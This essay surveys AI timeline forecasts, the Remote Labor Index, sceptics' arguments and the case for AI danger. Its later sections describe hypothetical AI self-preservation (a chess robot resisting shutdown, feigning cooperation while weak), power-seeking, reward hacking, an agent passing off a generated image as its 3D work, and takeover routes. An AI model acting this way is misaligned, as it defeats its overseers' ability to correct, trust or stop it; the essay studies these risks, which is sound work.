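The simple calculation stands in for the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation that also accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project now runs the simulation with three ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder: time horizons, uplift and revenue. For revenue, the project relates the leading AI company's sales to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sales have grown tenfold for every 15 points so far. The forecasters then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

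Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, and became a little more confident. But their agreement may not amount to three separate confirmations, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit what they already believed. They tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen what the simple uplift model gave when he set his own uplift figures.

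The authors also adjust the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had also chosen a later date than the group's previous model, which predicted December 2028 for a similar milestone. He said 2030 and now thinks that was the better answer. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

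### How the group's dates have moved

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds an AI that takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent within 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race to build AI continues and one in which it slows down. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that plenty of people talked about AI takeover but nobody was working through what it would look like.

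The title misled some readers about the forecast. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Much of the probability falls in the next few years, so the most likely year is early, but the chance of much later dates makes the median later.

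In 2025, a critic objected that the group's updated model gave dates years later than the story. The group replied that even with medians of 2029 and 2030, the model still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that superhuman coders would exist by the end of 2027.

The table gives medians only. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | AGI, Lifland |
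|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | — | 2030 (a slightly harder milestone) | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | — |
| November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | by the end of 2027 | around the end of 2027 |

The last row is approximate because in November the group forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, which must also be able to do all the coding, and gave a range of probabilities for AGI instead of a median.

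Lifland's median for AGI moved four years later in 2025 and then about seven years earlier in 2026. The later dates came partly from AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. This was largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The April revision reflected faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. The November revision came mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

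The group deserves credit for publishing these changes, whether the dates move earlier or later. Still, a reader who relied on Lifland's AGI date in January 2026 would have planned for a future that he considered much less likely by Christmas.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also get a date by checking how far events have followed a detailed scenario and adjusting the rest of its schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

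Those averages combine very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. It reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion four months late.

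Progress on time horizons received two grades because the published graph contained an error. It was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace on the curve the model should have produced.

Uplift, AI's contribution to software research, was much further behind, at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point by the group's own estimate. Critics argued that the 65% was therefore flattering, since much of it came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The group replied that revenue, which reflects how useful AI is, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. That seems a fair reply about usefulness in general, but revenue can grow because more customers sign up, and the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

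The scenario's descriptive predictions were also mixed. The AI Futures Project thinks it was right that coding automation would dominate early 2026, and roughly right about how far Chinese models would trail American ones. In the story, China consolidates its AI projects by the middle of the year, but this had not happened. Security at AI companies was probably weaker than predicted, and a survey showed much less public interest in AI than the group had expected.

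### What changed in November

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had run simulations with three sets of settings, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

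All of the authors now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development down. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
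| AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming an intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The earliest date, February 2027, needs the most caution. To get it, the authors kept their old model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. At most a few per cent of the simulations remained, and the authors had considered these unlikely in August. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. The dates moved later when the authors also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2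 in May.

Evidence on whether AI's judgement is that good is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which a Claude model matched human experts at judging research, on tasks with checkable answers. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and welcomed tests of more open-ended work.

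The authors considered whether the model's inputs or its structure had made it so far off, but came to no strong conclusion. A rough calculation suggests that the starting value for uplift was much too low, if METR is right. Cotra assumes that algorithms supply half of progress and that their rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. On those assumptions, doubling researchers' output makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and researchers would have to be nearly six times as productive to make it 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated an uplift of 2, for coding alone. The group had pushed its dates later in December 2025 because it assumed that AI would not speed up research much before it could do all the coding. That assumption now looked like the mistake.

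The METR estimate also reversed the group's verdict on its scenario, *AI 2027*. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, the group reproduced the scenario's trajectory with its model and found that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast in about April 2027. If Anthropic reached that speed in early November 2026, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on a measure where the group had earlier found it far behind.

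But the 1.7 figure depends on AI accounting for 80% of the speed-up, which outsiders mostly can't check because of Anthropic's redactions. If the true share were 40%, AI would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast, a result much less unlikely under the model.

### Benchmarks against office work

Another objection is that the trends measure the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs at their own staff's work. Extrapolating METR's results from capability scores, Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. He finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both sides, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. He also finds that OpenAI's internal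 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. That is still about fifteen times the 12 minutes for OpenAI's model, though Mythos comes from a different company.

METR designed its tasks to be tidy. They come with complete instructions, a program can mark them, and the people who set the human times were as new to the project as the AI was. An engineer's ordinary day involves half-remembered decisions and colleagues who want different things. Companies can also train their models on work that a program can mark, so models become especially good at it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's.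 For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates that horizons are only two or three times shorter than on METR's, far from Naam's 33 to 41 times, and that this gap probably isn't growing quickly.

Naam's critics have suggested that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which could greatly shorten the horizon measured at an 80% success rate. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks would explain a short horizon better than a slow-growing one, unless they have become more common.

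Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the November forecast is based mainly on Anthropic. Both could therefore be roughly right about the companies they describe. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would be correct even if only one company built one that year.

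## Why do some researchers expect it much later, or never?

Most sceptics now accept that AI is improving quickly, but they doubt that this will lead to superintelligence or sudden change. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams splits the view these sceptics oppose into three predictions: AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. He warns against dismissing its believers as charlatans, since many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records.

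A sceptic can reject any of these predictions. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, and doubts that automated research would keep speeding up. Others think that even very capable AI would change the world slowly, that present methods can't produce superintelligence, or that "surpassing human intelligence" has no clear meaning.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that change will be slow. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even technologies as far-reaching as electricity and the internet as "normal". They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

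Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July. A better model changes little outside the laboratory until people build products with it and firms reorganise their work around them. Before a hospital can rely on AI, for example, someone has to make it reliable, connect it to the hospital's records, supply knowledge that doctors have never written down, and perhaps change the law. Narayanan expects such work to take a couple of decades across the economy, so no new model will transform it overnight. He even agrees, in one sense, that AGI is already here, because today's models could transform the economy without improving further, as people gradually remove these obstacles.

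Reliability is the obstacle people mention most often. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can hand those tasks over. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that the benchmarks it examined don't distinguish between these cases. The team measured consistency along with other signs of reliability, such as whether an agent can tell that it has failed. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

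Narayanan uses software engineering as a case study because programmers adopted AI early. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would get through at most 1.5 times as much work. In a September note, he wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

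METR's assessment of Anthropic fits this less well. If AI caused most of a doubling in the company's pace of progress, it must have done more than save staff time on coding. But AI is unusually easy to use at an AI company, where staff build the tools, can check many results automatically, and don't need a regulator's approval for each experiment. Hospitals and law firms could take much longer to see similar gains.

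Employment has so far gone roughly as Narayanan would expect. There are more radiologists now than when Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete. AI translation was close to human quality nearly ten years ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same. One reason is that when a task gets cheaper, people want more of it.

These precedents may not hold for AI that can do almost anything. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to do the new jobs too.

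### Does intelligence bring control?

Narayanan also denies that greater intelligence would by itself put AI in charge, partly because there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, he argues that even a superintelligence couldn't predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's weather grow into large ones. It also couldn't skip clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

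He also thinks that people are limited at most tasks by their learning and tools, not their biology. AI is a tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. To surpass people, AI would have to outperform people who are using AI.

This works only while people still improve the result. In chess they mostly don't, since a grandmaster who overrules a strong program usually makes its play worse. But most jobs are less clearly defined than chess. Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every task anyone can specify, people would keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks. An engineer might hand over all the coding and still have to notice that the customer wants something else.

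*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the 2025 essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan argues that people can stay in control as long as they are involved at enough points. He makes an exception for AI that builds its own successors with nobody involved, and he thinks it would be better to regulate that than computing power or superintelligence.

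His optimism is therefore conditional. He believes people can prevent AI from owning and running companies, for instance, but says this will take hard political work and is "not guaranteed". He is right that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI control of a bank account or a factory. But a company has a reason to give an AI that control if removing the human intermediary would save money.

### Is an essential ingredient missing?

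Other sceptics think today's methods will never produce superintelligence. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that if such machines are possible at all, they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that simply scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough".

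He may well be right about scaling, but AI companies also rely on better algorithms and new ways of training, such as the one behind reasoning models. If superintelligence needs further innovations, when it arrives depends on how fast people and AI find them. Newport calls the idea that AI will find them a "rhetorical crutch", but METR's evidence suggests AI is already speeding up the search.

The argument is easier to test when a sceptic says what AI lacks. Riemer and Peter emphasise continual learning and a body. People learn constantly by acting in the world and sensing the results, whereas the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Riemer and Peter add that models have no goals of their own. The software around the model stores an agent's goal and gives it to the model again at every step.

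These descriptions are accurate, but the limits they describe matter less than they seem to. The model broke in even though it learned nothing from doing so. A goal in a text file can guide an agent through days of work, much as a written contract can guide a builder. An agent can also keep notes on what a supplier agreed to, and developers can train the next model on what went wrong with the current one.

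But notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. Narayanan observes that people who sleep on a problem can come back with a better way of thinking about it, which today's systems can't do. He suspects this helps explain why AI is less creative than people. In July he thought language models were "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of science, which connect seemingly unrelated fields, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

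There have been more exceptions since, including Astra's results in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Narayanan thinks more broadly that AI does best where answers are easy to check, and mathematical proofs are. But checking a proof only shows whether an idea worked, and the AI still had to find the idea. His own team found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, though he wrote in September that developers might soon overcome this.

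The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models lack a model of the physical world, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds systems with one. Language models have meanwhile improved at some physical tasks. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 64.9% for the new model and 27.6% for its predecessor. A simulation is much simpler than the real world, so this doesn't refute LeCun, but such a large gain makes it harder to argue that language models have reached their limit.

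Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, the kind that ordinary programs carry out. AI agents now do some of this by writing and running programs. Their successes are consistent with his view, but they also suggest that developers can add a missing capability to existing systems without starting again.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests several of these arguments because it measures how much real freelance work AI can do. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

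Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the work requires, and the professional's finished version. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the agent's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

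| Date | Best AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rate has risen from 2.5% of the 240 projects to about 41% in little more than a year. Much of the latest rise came from a single model, since the next best in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

In 2025, many of the AI agents' attempts failed for basic reasons. Mazeika and colleagues found that about 36% of submissions were incomplete and 18% had problems such as corrupt files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July, the failures were sometimes harder to spot. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an engagement ring by Fable 5 that looked good until someone examined the prongs. For another project,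 GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was supposed to show it.

Part of the rise may come from the agents' working conditions rather than better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. But clients care about the result, so better tools count as progress too.

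These scores are strong evidence against the idea that AI can pass tests but can't do complete pieces of paid work. They also show that AI can improve quickly at work that a computer can't mark. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did. Fable 5.2 did its work without a body and without changing its weights along the way.

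However, the index can't test learning on the job, because each project comes with all the information it requires. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work with clients, such as tutoring, or in teams, such as project management. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. An AI that scored 100% might still be worse than people at much of the other work.

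AI does less well when it has to meet the standards of a particular workplace. Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. Even so, the work may not be usable, because someone has to finish a report that misses a third of its requirements. In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

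The index also doesn't measure how quickly firms will use AI, which is Narayanan's main concern. At a success rate of 41.3%, someone still has to check every project. The human judges needed only 11 minutes on average in 2025, but they had a professional's version to compare against, which a real client would not have.

Suppose a client who would normally pay a freelancer $600, roughly the average in the index, first tries AI for $150 and hires the freelancer only if the AI fails. The $150 was the Center for AI Safety's spending limit per project for Fable 5. At a success rate of 2.5%, this costs an average of $735 per project, so hiring the freelancer straight away would be cheaper. At 41.3%, it costs about $502, a saving of 16% before the cost of checking the AI's work. The saving would be smaller if AI succeeded mostly at cheaper projects, as it did in 2025, when the best agent completed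 2.5% of the projects but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

The break-even point in this example is a success rate of 25%. Fable 5.2 is well above that, but its predecessor was below it, at 17.9%. Firms might therefore ignore AI for years and then adopt it quickly once it starts to save them money, so slow adoption in the past is only a rough guide to future adoption.

So far, freelance work seems to be changing more than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. That fits Narayanan's expectations, though larger budgets for some projects don't show how many other projects clients now do with AI instead of hiring freelancers.

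### Does AI have to be more intelligent overall?

The index also supports Riemer and Peter's claim that human and machine abilities don't lie on a single scale. On METR's software tasks, models fail more often as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long freelance projects as on short ones, or slightly better. In minutes, models can finish coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled professional does quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because of this unevenness. The unevenness is also a reason not to apply forecasts based on time horizons to work outside software.

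But AI can transform the economy or endanger people without being more intelligent than humans overall. If AI can make a good enough animated advertisement for less, the animator loses the job, even if the same AI would be useless at fixing a pipe.

An AI that is much better than people at finding flaws in software could also do great damage, even if it can't transcribe a tune. Anthropic therefore limits what Fable 5.2 will do in cybersecurity and biology, and redirects many questions on those subjects to less capable models.

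The objection is stronger against the fear that AI will overpower humanity. An AI that is far better than people at some tasks isn't necessarily better at the rest, so anyone who expects a takeover has to explain which abilities it would require and whether AI is acquiring them. For example, a takeover might require keeping a secret plan going for months as circumstances change, and an AI that was bad at this might fail however good it was at mathematics. But developers are trying to make AI better at long, complicated work, so such a weakness may not last.

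## Why might an AI more intelligent than people be dangerous?

An AI able to overpower humanity would be a threat only if it had a reason to do so. The main argument for danger is that an AI could pursue almost any ambitious goal better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. If its goal differs from what people intended, it therefore has a reason to take power from them, even if it has nothing against them. This is a good argument that a catastrophe is possible, but people who have studied it put the probability anywhere from about 1% to near certainty.

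Another argument is that even an obedient superintelligence could be dangerous, because it would give enormous power to whoever used it, and they might use that power to do harm.

### The chess robot

Gizmodo notes that people who quote Good's 1965 passage about the last invention almost always leave out his condition that the machine be docile. In 1959, Good had written that such machines might bring utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. But he did not explain why a machine might not be docile.

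An AI more intelligent than people might be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If the robot can foresee the results of its actions and picks the actions that best serve its goal, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to improve its own algorithms, which would help it win future games, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then win less chess. More computing power and energy would help it too, so it has a reason to take them even if they belong to someone else. Omohundro thought that without very careful design the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

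He called these tendencies drives, but they need not involve feeling. They follow from having a goal and planning for it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a longer account from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot might also spread copies of itself across many places, so losing one would matter less.

A robot can have a strong reason to resist being switched off. Suppose its goal is to win games, and it expects to win 10,000 more if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. When a person reaches for the switch, even a 1% chance of stopping them is worth 100 games on average. But if nobody is reaching for the switch and the robot has a 95% chance of staying on if it behaves, it would expect to win fewer games by attempting a rebellion with a 10% chance of success. The robot would therefore cooperate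 while it was weak and might stop once it was strong, even though its goal hadn't changed, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

Omohundro also argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to plan this consistently. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you could travel in circles for ever and never be better off. In his view, an AI that examined itself would find such inconsistencies and remove them, until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score. This step in the argument is weak. People mostly leave their own inconsistent preferences in place, and showing what an AI would gain from consistency doesn't show that training would produce an AI that makes itself consistent.

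He conceded some exceptions to the rule about protecting goals. In a conflict, for example, an AI might benefit from giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting its opponent see that desire, because the opponent would then be less likely to attack.

### Almost any goal, much the same methods

Bostrom turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people can't assume that a very intelligent AI would be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. If so, people could predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

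Neither thesis assumes that the AI is malicious. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the danger arises because people need scarce resources that an AI may want to use for something else. Similarly, a firm that drains a pond to build houses harms the frogs without any hostility towards them. People could also threaten the AI's plans by switching it off or building a rival.

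One objection to orthogonality comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If moral truths exist, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström examines this objection as one of four challenges in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligence would behave this way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI built to play suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. Making it more intelligent wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it had learned what people mean by "good". Carlsmith also isn't reassured by the history of intelligent people who committed atrocities.

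A better objection is that Bostrom's thesis only covers what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals could still tend to go together in practice. The combinations of intelligence and goals that AI companies actually produce will depend on how they train their systems.

Instrumental convergence has limits too. Seizing power is worthwhile only for goals that are large or long-lasting enough to justify the effort and risk. An AI that books a flight needs a credit card, but it doesn't need to control a government. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which can't consider hiding the power cable because that isn't a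 move. But Omohundro was describing a robot that plans its actions in the world, and an AI agent with access to a computer and the internet is closer to that robot than to a chess program.

### Does intelligence bring goals with it?

An AI more intelligent than people could be dangerous even if it had no purposes of its own, because it might pursue something its developers didn't want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that even superintelligent models would be tools, which do nothing unless people tell them to, but also explains why this isn't enough to make them safe. An AI trained to collect points in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting them, and never finished the race.

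Carlsmith takes a different version of the objection more seriously, which is that people might automate most work with collections of specialised systems, none of which plans ahead in the relevant way. A squirrel buries nuts for the winter without working out what else would help it survive, and an AI can carry out clever plans in a computer game without planning anything outside the game.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, doubts that AI could be very capable without planning in pursuit of objectives. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that a system that designs a machine for some job has to pick out, from a vast number of possible designs, the few that would work in the real world, and he counts that as planning of this kind. Carlsmith partly agrees but asks whether such planning would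 extend to seizing power, and nobody has shown that it must.

Whether intelligence requires goals may matter less than it did, because companies are deliberately building AI that can take a goal and carry it out, and customers pay for it. The physicist Michael Nielsen predicted this in a talk about superintelligence. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) lists personal assistants, trading systems and military robots among the products that work better when they can act for themselves.

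### Goals that nobody chose

Omohundro's robot had the goal that its engineers gave it, but nobody writes a neural network's goals directly. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their version of the argument on this fact. Many different drives could lead to the same high-scoring behaviour during training, and developers can't yet tell which ones they have produced.

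Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped them do it. People inherited the taste but not a concern for passing on their genes, and they later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI that developers had rewarded for helping users might acquire a drive that merely accompanied helping, such as getting users to express approval. With more power and more options, it could find ways to satisfy that drive that helped nobody.

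Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. They argue that very few of the drives training might produce would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people, and that a superintelligent AI would win any conflict with humanity. Engineers normally make things safe by studying failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to study the first serious failure of a superintelligence. They therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether.

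An obvious reply is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. An older worry was that an AI told to make paperclips would take the instruction literally and turn everything into paperclips, but today's chatbots understand that nobody wants that. A system trained on so much human text, and then rewarded for behaving decently, is also unlikely to end up with goals picked at random.

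An AI could understand human values without having them. A con man understands honesty well and uses that understanding to cheat people. AI models are also trained to predict human writing that expresses greed, revenge and the love of power. Even an AI with roughly human values might be dangerous if it had far more power than any person has ever had.

The comparison with evolution has its own weakness, because developers can test an AI, notice a bad tendency and train it again, whereas nothing in evolution checked whether people cared about their genes. Carlsmith gives some probability to the possibility that "if you just don't train them to kill you, they won't kill you". One reader of Soares's comments asked why a model that had learned acceptable goals should lose them as it became more capable. Imperfect training can also leave much of the intended result in place. Although people use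 contraception, most parents still care a great deal about their children.

Developers could also try to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, whatever its other goals. Yudkowsky considers this kind of deference unnatural in a capable AI, because an AI good enough at finding ways around every obstacle will tend to treat its own shutdown as another obstacle. Carlsmith answers that a perfect butler makes plans, understands the world and still defers to his employer. Both positions are coherent, but there is no superintelligence yet on which to test them.

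Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that trained AI could acquire goals nobody intended. But to justify being nearly certain of disaster, they must also show that testing, retraining and training on text written by people together do almost nothing to make those goals safe, and their analogy with evolution does not show this.

### From greater ability to the loss of human power

Some writers point to chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on people, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how people evolved, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

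A capable AI could gain power in many ways. It could hire or blackmail people, influence politics, develop new technology or weapons, and coordinate with thousands of copies of itself. Much of this could be peaceful, since an AI that sells useful services gains money and influence legally. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would look for ways around every attempt to contain it.

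As Narayanan argues, intelligence alone doesn't give an AI control of anything. People would have to hand over some control or fail to protect it. Nielsen thinks they will, because they have already handed some control to machines. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. Nielsen also doubts that people could simply turn off a harmful AI once powerful interests depended on it, and asks whether anyone could now turn off Facebook.

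One reason for hope is that other AIs, including those that companies and governments use for defence, could detect a dangerous AI and compete with it. This would help if at least some of the defenders were reliable, but defenders trained in similar ways could share the same faults. Carlsmith adds that AIs with fairly different goals might still cooperate against people, and that safer AI may cost more or do less, which would put careful defenders at a disadvantage. A balance of power among AIs might also protect only the AIs, much as rival colonial empires checked one another for centuries with little benefit to the people they ruled.

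The danger depends largely on whether smaller failures would come early enough for people to learn from them. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks AI's ability can jump suddenly. He argues that a hundred thousand hours of trained engineers' work can produce things that a million hours of six-year-olds' work cannot, so a modest improvement in the quality of thinking might take AI from harmless to unstoppable. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, long before any could cross the Atlantic.

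The two also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Soares points to Covid-19, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He did not expect the world to respond by banning even risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but thinks nuclear power accidents are instructive too, because they led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that continued the research. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough to prompt this response, but thinks an AI able to kill 50 million people would probably be able to kill everyone.

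### Carlsmith's six premises

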